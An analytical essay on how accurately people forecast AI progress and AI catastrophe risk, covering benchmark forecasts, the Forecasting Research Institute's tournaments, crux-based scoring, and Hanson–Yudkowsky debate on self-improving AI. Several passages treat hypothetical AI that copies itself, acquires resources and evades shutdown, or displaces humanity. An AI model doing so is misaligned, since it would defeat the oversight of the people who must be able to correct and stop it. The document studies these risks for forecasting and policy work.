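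In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), the writer and panel member Benjamin Todd checked his own and other people's forecasts against events. He reports that his forecast of 6 hours by the end of the year still seemed on track in October. His forecasts for FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems, were much less accurate. In August 2025 he forecast a top score of 32% by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030, which was more optimistic than most of the panel. The top score reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026.

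Part of that last jump may come from changes to the benchmark. Its makers fixed errors in 42% of the problems in June 2026, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026). A model gets no credit for a correct solution if the official answer is wrong, so some of the earlier scores were probably too low. The forecasts were still too low, since the score had passed Todd's figure for 2026 before the corrections.

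Other people predicted the FrontierMath score almost exactly. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* analyses a survey of 421 people, mostly recruited through the AI Digest newsletter and its social media. Around the start of 2025, their median forecast for the end of the year was 40%, and the result was 40.7%. Todd had newer data in August but forecast a lower score for a year later. It was therefore possible to foresee the result, at least a year ahead.

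### Forecasts about famous mathematical problems

The Millennium Prize Problems are seven mathematical problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offered prizes in 2000. Mathematicians had solved only one by 2025. In a December 2024 survey that Todd cites, more than 1,000 AI researchers gave a median date of about 2054 for AI to solve a problem of this kind. The median forecast from 17 people on Metaculus' *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem* (2024) was December 2035. Alexander's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (2026) reports that in summer 2026 top human and AI forecasters gave a 5% chance that AI would solve one that year.

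In September 2026, OpenAI announced an AI system's solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations that describe how fluids flow. Todd writes that AI seems to have solved it, though formal validation could take several years. By October, AI had solved hundreds of other open problems. Todd had given a 7% chance of a solution by the end of 2027. He had expected a larger gap between AI's ability to answer hard questions with known answers and its ability to have new ideas. Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, was one of the few people to predict the result. The AI critic Gary Marcus called Schmidt's July 2025 forecast "pure fantasy".

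The Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts* shows one person choosing among reference classes for this question. Dan Mayland, a superforecaster who also works on the panel, rejected a base rate of one solution in 25 years, because the problems were much older than the prize. He put their average age at about 100 years. The difference matters:

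one solution in 25 years: 1 − (24/25)⁵ ≈ 18% in five years

one solution in 700 problem-years, with six problems left: 1 − (1 − 6/700)⁵ ≈ 4% in five years

Both figures come from problems that only human mathematicians had been trying to solve, so neither accounts for AI. Mayland also considered benchmarks, but was unsure whether they were relevant to problems that require very long thought. His forecast was influenced most by Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who had said in early 2025 that his company might be a year and a half from solving one. Mayland had to decide whether this was ordinary AI hype. His forecast for 2030 was 40%, compared with the panel's median of 20%. OpenAI, a rival company, announced its solution about two months after the date Hassabis had suggested.

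Mayland gave only a 2% chance for 2027, and that forecast will probably score well. The panel's question required the Clay institute to accept the solution, which its rules don't allow until at least two years after publication, so a proof from September 2026 cannot qualify before late 2028. Mayland suggested that some of the low forecasts for 2030 may also reflect these rules rather than doubts about AI. Such forecasts are hard to compare with the date of the proof, because a forecaster can be right about the question while being badly wrong about what AI will do.

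Estimating how often AI models succeed also requires counting their failures. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) tested several models on 68 conjectures associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős that were still open in August 2026, and gave the models $300 to spend on each. GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68 (3%). Bloom had picked the problems partly for their difficulty, and companies may spend far more than $300 on a famous one. Even so, someone who counted only the announced proofs would have overestimated the chance that a model of that time could settle a given conjecture.

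### Surveys about human-level AI

Forecasts of human-level AI have changed a great deal, and they depend heavily on how the question is asked. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in October 2023 for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. The combined forecast gave a 50% chance that by 2047 unaided machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people. In 2022, before the release of ChatGPT, the date had been 2060, and it had moved by only one year since 2016.

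The wording of the question made an even larger difference than the 13-year shift. Researchers put the 50% date 17 years away when they were given probabilities and asked for years, but 34 years away when they were given years and asked for probabilities. When Grace and colleagues asked another group about machines doing every occupation, instead of every task, the 50% date was 2116, which was 69 years later. The two questions also had different introductions, but such a long gap between such similar achievements is hard to believe.

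In spring 2026, the panel's experts gave a median date of 2050 for an AI system that beats strong professionals at nearly all non-physical work, at no more than five times the cost. The panel's superforecasters gave 2047. Both dates assume that the system arrives before 2100, which each group thought 80% likely. The experts' date was 24 years away, as the researchers' date had been in 2023. This is weak evidence that people habitually place human-level AI about a generation ahead, because the definitions differ.

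Panelists revised their views of AI's eventual importance upward between summer 2025 and spring 2026. On a ten-level scale with electricity at level 8, the experts' average forecast for 2040 rose from 7.86 to 8.06, and the superforecasters' rose from 7.50 to 7.89.

### Forecasts that were about right or too fast

The 421 respondents to the AI Digest survey were unusual. Half expected machines to outperform humans at every task by 2030, and most had only a few years' experience in AI. Their forecasts for the end of 2025 had mixed accuracy.

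| Measure | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 40% | 40.7% |
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research problems) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software problems) | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity tasks) | 62% | 82% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who call technology the country's top problem | 2% | 0.6% |

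The year-ahead forecasts were close on most benchmarks, far too low on revenue and far too high on public concern. Forecasters who expected human-level AI by 2030 were no more accurate than the others.

Ajeya Cotra, who came third in that survey, published ten forecasts for 2026 on the blog Planned Obsolescence. She gave AI an 80% chance of managing each of five tasks by the end of the year and a 20% chance for each of five harder ones, which implies about five successes. Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) scores the forecasts in mid-August. By then AI had probably managed three of the easier tasks, including a perfect olympiad score, and arguably one of the harder ones, research fit for a top mathematics journal. It had not come close to organising a wedding. Cotra estimated that AI was reaching milestones 30% to 50% faster than she had predicted, with mathematics furthest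 ahead of her predictions.

Some famous predictions set dates that were much too early. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) had resolved five predictions by September 2026, and only the one about olympiad gold had come true. Elon Musk expected AI to be smarter than any human by the end of 2025, and the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton expected it to make radiologists obsolete by 2021. The site selects the most prominent predictions, which are likely to be the boldest, so its 20% success rate is not a fair base rate for all AI forecasts. Todd found that AI company leaders were only slightly too optimistic, and that what they expected within six months usually took six to 18 months. This suggests that forecasters should use the leaders' timelines but lengthen them.

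The record of past technologies was a better guide to AI's effect on the economy. Most forecasters expected no large effect on GDP or employment by 2026, and Todd says they were right. But they underestimated how widely people would use AI. Most expected it to assist with 4% of work tasks by the end of 2025, but the actual figure was 5.7%. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have annualised revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but it passed $100 billion in July. This revenue is still tiny compared with the American economy, so it can grow several-fold in a year without much visible effect on GDP.

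Mayland based his forecast for driverless taxis on how past technologies had spread. These taxis provided 0.27% of American ride-hailing trips in late 2024, and he assumed that their share would double every year, reaching 2.2% in 2027 and 17.3% in 2030. The median expert expected 7.3% in 2027. Mayland thought the experts were paying too little attention to regulators and to the work of expanding from city to city. If he is right, a superforecaster's caution will have helped in forecasting driverless taxis, even though it was a mistake in forecasting mathematics.

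### Why so many forecasts were too slow

Todd attributes his own errors mainly to his choice of trend. In early 2025 it was unclear whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so he often placed his forecasts halfway between that trend and the slower one before it. This was reasonable, since short bursts of growth often fade, but the faster trend continued and every forecast he made this way was too low.

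He also made an arithmetical mistake that is easy to make with low scores. When a benchmark score is growing exponentially, a rise from 2% to 4% is as large a step as one from 10% to 20%. If a score has just doubled from 2% to 4%, a forecaster who adds two points each period expects 10% after three more periods, while one who keeps doubling expects 32%. The doubling has to slow as the score nears 100%, but by then the first forecast is far too low.

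Other forecasters seem not to have used the trend at all. Epoch AI read the reasons that people in the AI Digest survey gave for their low forecasts on Cybench. Many argued from how hard the benchmark looked instead of extending past scores, and some expected AI companies to hide good results on a cybersecurity test to avoid scrutiny. Both arguments are inside views, and they made the forecasts worse.

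Alexander calls AI a "forecasting anomaly", a field in which methods that work elsewhere seem to fail, but adds that some experts see no problem to explain. The statistics partly support those experts, because forecasts about mathematics, coding and revenue all depend on the same underlying progress, and a single unexpected acceleration could produce dozens of misses. This explains the misses of 2025 better than those of 2026, when forecasters had already seen the acceleration. It also does not explain why the superforecasters in Steinhardt's contest repeated their mistake in the second year.

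Forecasting is a skill that some people expected AI to acquire slowly. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future*, the statistician Nate Silver expects AI to need 10 to 15 years to match top human forecasters, while the economist Tyler Cowen expects one or two. By July 2026 the best systems had probably caught up, according to the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, found ten professionals ahead of a team of the ten best bots, but by a margin too small to distinguish from chance. However, Alexander reports that AI forecasters, like human ones, underestimate AI progress.

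Extrapolating a trend can also underestimate progress if AI speeds up the research that produces better AI. *AI 2027*, a scenario that Kokotajlo and others published in 2025, was built around this mechanism. Todd reports that events have moved at 70% to 90% of the scenario's pace, so it was too fast but more accurate than most forecasts. In November 2026, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues predicted in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI able to replace a company's human researchers would probably arrive in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slowed down. In August, Kokotajlo, who expected the fastest progress of the group, had given such AI only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029.

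They changed their minds because METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress at about twice the historical rate, with perhaps 80% of the acceleration due to AI. METR would not have been surprised by any figure from 1.3 to 3 times. At 1.3 times, AI would add only about a quarter to the speed of research, which would be a weak reason to bring the forecast forward by more than a year.

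## The chance that AI causes a catastrophe this century

The tournament that tested short-range AI forecasts, which ran from June to October 2022, also asked experts and superforecasters how likely various dangers were to kill much of humanity by 2100. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, the organisers paid bonuses to people who wrote persuasive explanations and accurately predicted other participants' forecasts. They could not pay people for being right about 2100 because the outcomes were not yet known.

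A catastrophe meant the death of at least 10% of the world's population within five years. The table gives the median forecasts, with AI experts answering about AI and nuclear experts about nuclear war.

| Outcome by 2100 | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe from any cause | 20% | 9% |
| Human extinction from any cause | 6% | 1% |
| Catastrophe from AI | 12% | 2.13% |
| Human extinction from AI | 3% | 0.38% |
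| Human extinction from nuclear war | 0.55% | 0.074% |

The groups were furthest apart on AI in percentage points. In relative terms, they were about as far apart on extinction from nuclear war, since the experts' probability was seven to eight times the superforecasters' for both risks. People who gave high estimates for AI also tended to give high estimates for pathogens and nuclear weapons. Part of the disagreement may therefore be about how fragile the world is, as Ezra Karger, the institute's research director, suggests in the interview *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024).

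The experts were not a random sample of their fields. About 42% had attended a meetup of the effective altruism movement, where concern about AI is common, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Half the experts dropped out before the end. The wording of the questions may also have mattered. When the organisers asked members of the public for odds, such as 1 in 1,000, instead of percentages, estimates of extinction risk fell by a factor of about a million. One of the institute's employees expected a smaller effect among the tournament's participants, but the organisers had not tested this.

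Four months of discussion barely changed either group's views. Some participants blamed the format, in which a written reply could take more than a week to arrive. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg et al., 2025) suggests that people look for evidence that confirms their views, especially when no result will soon prove them wrong. It reports that the participants most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the long run but not for the short run, and overestimated how worried everyone else was. The difference between their long-run and short-run forecasts need not reflect bias, since someone who expects AI to become dangerous only after it surpasses humans has no reason to make extreme forecasts about the next two years.

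### Two starting points

The institute tried again in April and May 2023 with fewer people and much more help. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues) describes an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together to find out what evidence would change their minds, between 11 sceptics and 11 concerned participants. The sceptics were nine superforecasters and two experts who had all put the chance of extinction from AI below 1% in the tournament. The concerned participants were AI safety researchers and others who knew the subject well, and the organisers expected them to give more than 10%. The organisers picked people for their disagreement, so the two groups' medians do not measure what experts in general believe.

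The main question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, defined as either extinction or a collapse that kept the population below 1 million or world output below $1 trillion for at least a million years. Over eight weeks, the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31. Every two weeks, each person had a video call with someone from the other group and had to summarise that person's view.

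The sceptics' median moved from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's from 25% to 20%. The debate contributed little to even this small convergence. Three of the six concerned participants who lowered their forecasts credited how governments and the public had reacted to AI that spring, after the release of GPT-4. By the end, each side could state the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding was not the main problem. The gap also remained when the question allowed for survivors. The concerned group's median forecast for AI killing more than 60% of humanity within five years was 32%, and the sceptics' was 1%.

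Rosenberg and colleagues trace much of the disagreement to two starting points. The sceptics began from a world that usually changes slowly, where new technology takes decades to spread and people respond to danger. The concerned participants began from what happened to other species when a more intelligent one arrived, such as the large mammals that died out on most continents after humans appeared. Both groups agreed that extraordinary claims need extraordinary evidence. The sceptics found it extraordinary to claim that a species hundreds of thousands of years old would die out by 2100, while the concerned participants found it extraordinary to claim that humanity would survive alongside machines much smarter than itself.

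Each starting point led to its own chain of steps. Suppose that AI destroys humanity only if five things go wrong, each with a 50% chance given the ones before. The risk is then about 3%. Now suppose instead that humanity survives only if five things go right, each again with a 50% chance given the ones before. The risk is then about 97%. Breaking the problem into steps cannot settle the dispute, because the forecaster has already decided which outcome happens by default.

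### What a crux is worth

The participants and organisers thought of about 250 possible cruxes, nearly all of them events that might happen by 2030. Participants spent ten minutes on each of 33 cruxes and about an hour on each of four. They estimated how likely each event was, and how likely an existential catastrophe would be if the event happened.

Rosenberg and colleagues scored the cruxes in two ways. Value of information measures how much one person expects to learn. Let u be the person's current probability of catastrophe, c the probability of the crux event, u₁ the probability of catastrophe if the event happens and u₀ the probability if it does not. Then

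value of information = c × D(u₁, u) + (1 − c) × D(u₀, u)

where D(a, b) = a log₁₀(a/b) + (1 − a) log₁₀((1 − a)/(1 − b))

D is zero if the forecast stays the same and grows as the forecast moves. In their example, Alice gives catastrophe a 20% chance and thinks there is a 35% chance that AI will copy itself and avoid shutdown by 2030. Her forecast would rise to 28% if it did and fall to 15.7% if it did not. The value of information for this crux is 0.0045. Knowing for certain whether the catastrophe would happen would have a value of 0.217, so resolving the crux would provide about 2% of that value.

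Most of the cruxes were worth less than that to the median participant. The median person in either group would learn nothing from finding out whether American economic growth had sped up or whether testing of AI models had become compulsory. Among the questions about 2030, each group would learn most from whether people it trusted had changed their minds. The sceptics trusted superforecasters, and the concerned group trusted five well-known alignment researchers, who study how to make AI pursue the goals people intend. The median sceptic would learn nothing if the alignment researchers changed their minds.

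The other score, value of discrimination, measures how much closer a crux should bring two people. It treats the disagreement between probabilities a and b as

(a − b) × (log odds of a − log odds of b)

and compares the disagreement now with the average disagreement after the answer is known. The best crux was whether METR, or a similar group, would conclude by the end of 2030 that AI models could copy themselves, acquire resources and evade shutdown outside the laboratory. The middle pair on this measure were a sceptic with the alias Blake and a concerned participant with the alias Yael.

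| | Blake | Yael | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of catastrophe now | 0.20% | 22.9% | 22.7 |
| If METR finds these abilities | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 |
| If METR does not | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 |
| Chance that METR finds them | 15% | 31.5% | |

To weight the two results, Rosenberg and colleagues took the geometric mean of the pair's odds, √(0.176 × 0.460) = 0.285, which is a probability of 22%. The expected gap is then

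0.22 × 30.3 + 0.78 × 19.2 ≈ 21.7 points

or one point less than before. On their logarithmic scale the reduction is 5.35%, which they express as 1.2 of the 22.7 points.

The expected convergence is small partly because a positive finding from METR would widen the gap between the two forecasts. Blake's would hardly move, while Yael's would rise by more than seven points. The forecasts would converge only if METR found nothing, because Yael's would then fall.

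A consistent forecaster cannot expect new evidence to move their own forecast in a particular direction, because they would already have moved it. By Yael's own odds, the average forecast after the answer is 0.315 × 30.5 + 0.685 × 19.4 = 22.9, the same as before. The average falls only when it is calculated with the pair's combined probability for the finding, which is lower than Yael's. If two people agree on how likely an event is, they cannot expect learning whether it happened to narrow the gap between their forecasts in percentage points, however important the event.

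The same limit applies to the sceptics, so someone who puts the risk at 0.1% cannot consistently see more than a 10% chance of ever raising that estimate to 1%. The median sceptic said that the METR finding would raise their estimate tenfold, to 1%, but put the chance of that finding at only 1%.

Some pairs show larger effects than the median pair. For one of them, answering the METR question would remove 23% of the disagreement. Resolving some other cruxes would widen the disagreement. If at least three of the five alignment researchers halved their estimates, the median concerned participant's estimate would drop to 6%, but this probably won't happen, and if it doesn't, the estimate would rise to 32%. The sceptics' estimates would stay the same either way, so the gap should grow.

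These scores depend on people knowing how they would react to events, which is doubtful. One question described two AI disasters by 2030, the second larger than the first. After thinking for ten minutes, the median concerned participant said this would raise the risk of existential catastrophe to 37%. After an hour on a nearly identical question, the median was 17%, below the group's starting point. Concerned participants also expected new policies to make little difference, yet some lowered their forecasts that same spring because politicians had begun to pay attention.

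### Agreement over a thousand years

One participant suggested asking about later centuries and a wider set of bad outcomes, including extinction, the population halving, and average well-being falling below 4 on a ten-point scale.

| Period in which AI causes one of these outcomes | Concerned | Sceptics |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 3% | 12% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 1% | 20% |
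| Any time in the thousand years | 40% | 30% |

At the end of the project, the groups' median estimates for existential catastrophe by 2100 differed by a factor of about 170. Including a wider set of outcomes cut this to less than five, even with the same deadline. Extending the deadline removed most of the remaining difference, because the sceptics thought most of the risk came after 2100.

The groups agreed that AI would probably outperform humans at more than 95% of economically relevant mental work by 2100. The sceptics put the chance at 90% and the concerned group at 88%. But the concerned group's median date for AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, while the sceptics' was 2450. The sceptics expected some important tasks to still require people, and robots to lag behind software. They also gave a 20% chance that people would develop powerful AI by 2100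 but not use it widely, compared with the concerned group's 4%.

The disagreement therefore seems to be more about urgency than about whether AI is dangerous. Several sceptics considered their own forecasts alarmingly high, and one called a 1% risk "a high risk". Timing is still important, because a society with four centuries to prepare can wait for evidence.

### Other classes for AI

A forecaster could treat AI as one more new technology. Gildea's study of technology booms covered nearly 800 technologies, none of which wiped out humanity. Laplace's rule then gives the next one a chance of about 1/802, or 0.12%, of doing so. The sceptics' final median was also 0.12%, although they did not calculate it this way. This class reflects how slowly inventions usually spread and how often people learn to control them. But most of its members could never have killed everyone, so their record is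 weak evidence about a technology that might. If the forecaster kept only nuclear weapons and engineered pathogens, the same rule would give 1/4 from two cases.

Earlier predictions of doom are another possible class. One sceptic cited the Y2K scare, when people feared that computers would fail at the start of 2000. It is an awkward example because programmers spent years fixing the fault, which may have prevented the failures. Arguments for AI catastrophe do resemble many failed predictions, because they rely on several steps with little direct evidence. But any record of extinction predictions will contain only failures because, as with nuclear war, only survivors can read it. A fairer class would contain warnings of disasters that people could have survived, including some that came true, such as Rajan's warning about banks.

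The class of displaced species involves a large difference in intelligence, which is the feature that worries people about AI. But people build AI, train it and can test it before release, while the displaced species had no such control over humans. The base rate also depends on which animals count. Humans wiped out many of the largest mammals, but most smaller ones survived, and rats have thrived. One concerned participant lowered their forecast after learning more about how often other species had died out. Many of the extinctions also took far longer than the 77 years between the study and 2100.

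The reference class closest to the subject is the deaths AI has already caused. In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, the blogger titotal expects that counting them would give a very low chance of extinction, if there were enough deaths to establish a trend. But the count would describe current AI, and the dispute is about systems that do not exist yet.

### Hanson and Yudkowsky on jumps in growth

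The economist Robin Hanson proposed a very small reference class, the past jumps in the rate of economic growth. He debated it in 2008 with Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early researcher on the dangers of AI, on a blog where both wrote. By Hanson's estimates, the human economy doubled about every 250,000 years during the hunter-gatherer era, about every 1,000 years after farming began, and about every 15 years after industry began. Growth became about 250 times faster with farming and nearly 70 times faster with industry. Another jump of that size would cut the doubling time to between three weeks and three months.

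Hanson thought that machines able to replace human workers could cause such a jump. Someone who uses this class, rather than the class of ordinary technologies, would therefore expect enormous change. They might also expect many people to share in the change, because no small group took over the world when farming or industry began. Useful ideas leaked out, and rivals copied them or traded with those who had them.

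Yudkowsky replied that human brains had stayed much the same throughout the farming and industrial eras. An AI that could improve its own design would increase the intelligence producing the improvements, so each gain could speed up the next. He expected that a single project might pull far ahead of everyone else. He thought a better comparison was the evolution of human intelligence, in which fairly modest changes to an ape's brain produced a species that could reach the moon.

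In a 2010 essay, Yudkowsky argued that exchanging reference classes settles nothing. He accepted that the outside view works for students guessing when they will finish an essay, because a new essay is about as similar to past essays as those are to each other. But when a new case has different causes from past ones, each side can choose a class that suits it and refuse to discuss the matter further. The 2023 participants did roughly this when one side cited slow technologies and the other cited extinct mammals.

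Hanson answered that arguments about mechanisms are even easier to invent than reference classes. He wanted people to show that a concept works on familiar cases before applying it to distant ones. Economists had tested their ideas about growth and the spread of innovations against a great deal of history, but nobody had tested Yudkowsky's idea of an AI that rapidly improves itself.

Hanson's class contains two or three jumps, none of which ended in extinction. With three jumps, Laplace's rule gives a 1/5 chance that the next one will, which happens to match the concerned group's 20%. The class of 800 technologies also contained no extinctions, but it gave 0.12%. The two figures differ only because the classes contain different numbers of cases, so Yudkowsky is right that a forecaster has to explain which similarities matter. Hanson's demand for testing offers a way to do that, since a claimed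 similarity ought to predict something people can observe before the catastrophe.

Some of those observations are now available. METR's estimate that AI has sped up Anthropic's progress is early evidence for the feedback Yudkowsky described. The close competition between several AI companies fits Hanson's expectation that no project would leave the rest far behind. Neither observation shows what would happen if the feedback became much stronger.

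Hanson's class also shows that a forecaster can expect explosive growth without expecting extinction. In the 2023 study, the concerned group gave a 43% chance that world output would grow by more than 15% in some year before the end of 2070, while the sceptics gave 2%. Ten participants thought such growth would raise the risk of existential catastrophe, eight thought it would lower the risk, and four expected no effect. Some reasoned that an economy could grow that fast only if people had learned to control very capable AI.

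### Whether the estimates should guide policy

Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, argue that governments should not base decisions on these estimates. In their view, a government that restricts what people can do, for instance by limiting the open release of AI models, owes them a reason they can examine. A forecaster can justify a probability with past cases, a theory or a record of good judgment, but Narayanan and Kapoor argue that all three fail for AI.

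Experts have considered extinct animals, the industrial revolution and accidents with mass deaths as past cases. They conclude that we can't infer from any of these whether people will develop superintelligent AI or lose control of it. For asteroids, astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts and can use physics to extrapolate to large ones. AI depends on research and politics, which follow no such laws, so experts have to rely on judgment. In the 2022 tournament, a quarter of AI experts put the chance of extinction from AI at 12% or more, and a quarter of superforecasters put it close to zero.

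They also argue that a track record cannot show whether a forecaster exaggerates tiny risks. They imagine one forecaster who always gives the true probability and another who does the same but never goes below 1%. If the two answer different sets of questions, with true probabilities spread evenly from 0 to 1, then with a logarithmic score it would take around 100 million forecasts to show reliably that the first is better. Other scores would require even more.

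This example makes the problem look harder than it is, because almost all of the questions are about ordinary events. Suppose both forecasters answer the same 300 questions about independent rare events. The first gives each event a 1% chance, the second gives each a one-in-a-million chance, and none of the events happens. The chance of that result was 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%, by the first forecaster's estimates and nearly 100% by the second's, so the evidence favours the second by 20 to 1. Researchers can therefore detect forecasters who exaggerate rare risks by asking enough questions about such risks. The objection still holds in one respect, because researchers would have to assume that someone who judges other rare events well also judges the risk from AI well.

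Molly Hickman, who had worked on both of the institute's studies and by then worked for Metaculus, replied directly to Narayanan and Kapoor in *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment* (2024). Her main argument is that people who refuse to give probabilities still make forecasts, but in vaguer words. For example, Narayanan and Kapoor think that restricting AI could increase the risk, which is itself a forecast and raises the question of by how much.

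Hickman also values forecasts for how they change over time. Metaculus users put the chance of a Russian invasion of Ukraine at 34% in mid-December 2021, 45% in late January and 70% on 11 February, 13 days before the invasion. Newspapers and politicians meanwhile used phrases such as "distinct possibility". This is a good argument for using numbers in general, but it is weaker for forecasts about 2100, which nobody will be able to score in time to correct them. The Ukraine forecasters could watch troop movements and had a result within weeks.

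One of her examples shows how numbers can help people notice contradictions they would miss with words such as "unlikely" and "very unlikely". She imagines someone who puts the chance of human extinction from AI at one in a million, and the chance of an AI cyberattack that shuts down the American power grid for a day at 1%. After such an attack, this person would raise the extinction risk to one in a thousand. These estimates contradict one another, because 1% of one in a thousand is one in 100,000, which is already ten times the original extinction estimate.

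Narayanan and Kapoor argue convincingly that a government should not justify an expensive policy with a single estimate that other informed people would put a hundred times lower. But the range of estimates is still useful. A safeguard that is worth its cost at the sceptics' 0.12% is also worth it at 20%, while one that is worth its cost only at 20% needs further argument. In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, Lohn (2026) takes a similar middle position, accepting that expert judgment may be the best evidence available but recommending that policymakers also describe uncertainty in ways that do not require a probability.

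### The expert panel in 2026

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) gives the median expert's estimate of the chance of an AI catastrophe that kills more than 10% of humanity within five years. The institute's continuing panel answered questions about catastrophe between 19 May and 10 June 2026. The institute asked for an overall probability and for forecasts in two possible worlds. In one, progress is slow and AI in 2030 is a capable assistant. In the other, progress is rapid and AI in 2030 matches or surpasses the best humans at both mental and physical tasks.

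| AI catastrophe by | Slow progress | Rapid progress |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

Even with rapid progress, the figure for 2100 is slightly below the 12% that AI experts gave in 2022 for almost the same event. The two groups had different members, so the lower figure does not show that anyone became less worried. The median expert attributed about two-thirds of all catastrophic risk this century to AI in the rapid-progress scenario and about 30% in the slow-progress scenario.

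Combining the two columns into one estimate requires a probability of rapid progress, which the panel has not directly provided. In an earlier survey, the average expert expected 23% of panellists to say in 2030 that the rapid scenario fitted best. In the discussion of *Introducing LEAP*, readers pointed out that this was a forecast of other people's opinions, and the institute corrected its wording. If we used 23% anyway, and applied the slow scenario's risk to every other case, the chance of catastrophe by 2100 would be 0.23 × 10% + 0.77 × 2%, or about 4%.

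The panel considered smaller disasters much more likely. The median expert gave a 62% chance that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage by 2050, and the median superforecaster gave 70%.

Definitions also explain some other striking figures. In MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, 272 experts judged that 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk had at least a 10% chance of catastrophic outcomes within five years. The list includes discrimination, fraud and loss of privacy, so "catastrophic" presumably covers events far smaller than the deaths of 800 million people.

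### The 2023 cruxes so far

Most of the cruxes run until 2030, but events have already tested a few. One was whether AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem or another problem of similar fame. The sceptics gave this a 20% chance and the concerned group 10%, so OpenAI's solution of the Navier–Stokes problem in September 2026 favours the sceptics by two to one. The result should hardly change either group's view of the risk. The median sceptic had said it would mean a risk of 0.12% instead of 0.10%, and the median concerned participant 20% instead of 24%.

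The concerned group was closer on AI's skill at forecasting. It gave a 33% chance that AI would beat a team of superforecasters in 2030, compared with the sceptics' 19%, and the best systems had probably matched such a team by July 2026. Another crux was whether AI investment would collapse to a quarter of its 2021 level. A collapse would have reassured both groups, but investment has grown several-fold.

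Governments have begun to intervene, though not quite in the ways the questions described. The concerned group gave an 80% chance that the United States would require testing of AI systems before deployment, and the sceptics gave 10%. On 12 June 2026, the American government ordered that foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, be suspended. The Forecasting Research Institute's panel had just given a 50% chance of a restriction on a release by 2030, but the institute did not count this order because the models were already out.

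The METR question matters more than any of these. A positive finding could come at any time and would probably widen the gap between the groups. A negative finding should narrow it, but cannot come before the end of 2030.

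## When long historical records did better than models of mechanism

Several of the earlier disputes have at least a partial result, though nobody can yet say who was right about AI catastrophe. The table compares the main rival forecasts. A dagger (†) marks a figure that a forecaster could have calculated from records available at the time, though nobody is known to have given it.

| Question | One forecast | Rival forecast | What happened | Closer |
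|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of a Space Shuttle, per flight | Earlier rockets: 8%† | NASA's management: 1 in 100,000 | 2 losses in 135 flights | Rockets |
| Swine flu pandemic, 1976 | 250 years of pandemics: 4–8% a year† | Last two new strains: 75%† | No pandemic | 250-year record |
| American deaths from COVID-19 | Share infected in 1957: 330,000† | Ioannidis's scenario: 10,000 | About 350,000 in 2020, over 1 million by 2022 | 1957 |
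| Pandemic as deadly as COVID-19, per year | Epidemics since 1600: 0.8% | Simulation: 2–3% | Too early to tell | Unresolved |
| Reactor accidents with a meltdown, by 2011 | Record up to 1975: about 7† | WASH-1400: 0.7 | 3 | Neither |
| Nuclear war, per year | Years without an attack: 1.2%† | False-alarm model: 2% | None so far | Unresolved |
| American house prices falling about 14% in three years | Busts in 14 countries: 14–40%† | Lehman's analysts: 5% | Prices fell slightly more | 14 countries |
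| AI wins olympiad gold by July 2025 | Superforecasters: 2.3% | Experts: 8.6% | AI won gold | Experts |
| Existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 | Sceptics: 0.12% | Concerned group: 20% | Too early to tell | Unresolved |

Only three of the nine rows (future pandemics, reactors and nuclear war) compare a record with a full mechanism-based model, and the record did not clearly do better in any of them. When the long records did better, the comparison was mostly with shorter records or with an assumption.

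### Scoring by likelihood ratio

When both sides gave a probability, the likelihood ratio shows how much the outcome favours one of them. For olympiad gold, the ratio of the experts' probability to the superforecasters' was

8.6 / 2.3 ≈ 3.7

Someone who initially thought that one of these two probabilities was right, with even odds on each, should now think there is a 79% chance (3.7 in 4.7) that the experts' probability was right.

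If no AI had won gold, the ratio of the probabilities given to that outcome would have been 97.7 / 91.4, or 1.07 to 1 in the superforecasters' favour. It takes about 20 independent results of that kind to cancel one result like the olympiad. A forecaster who gives lower probabilities than a rival therefore loses much more when an event happens than they gain each time one doesn't.

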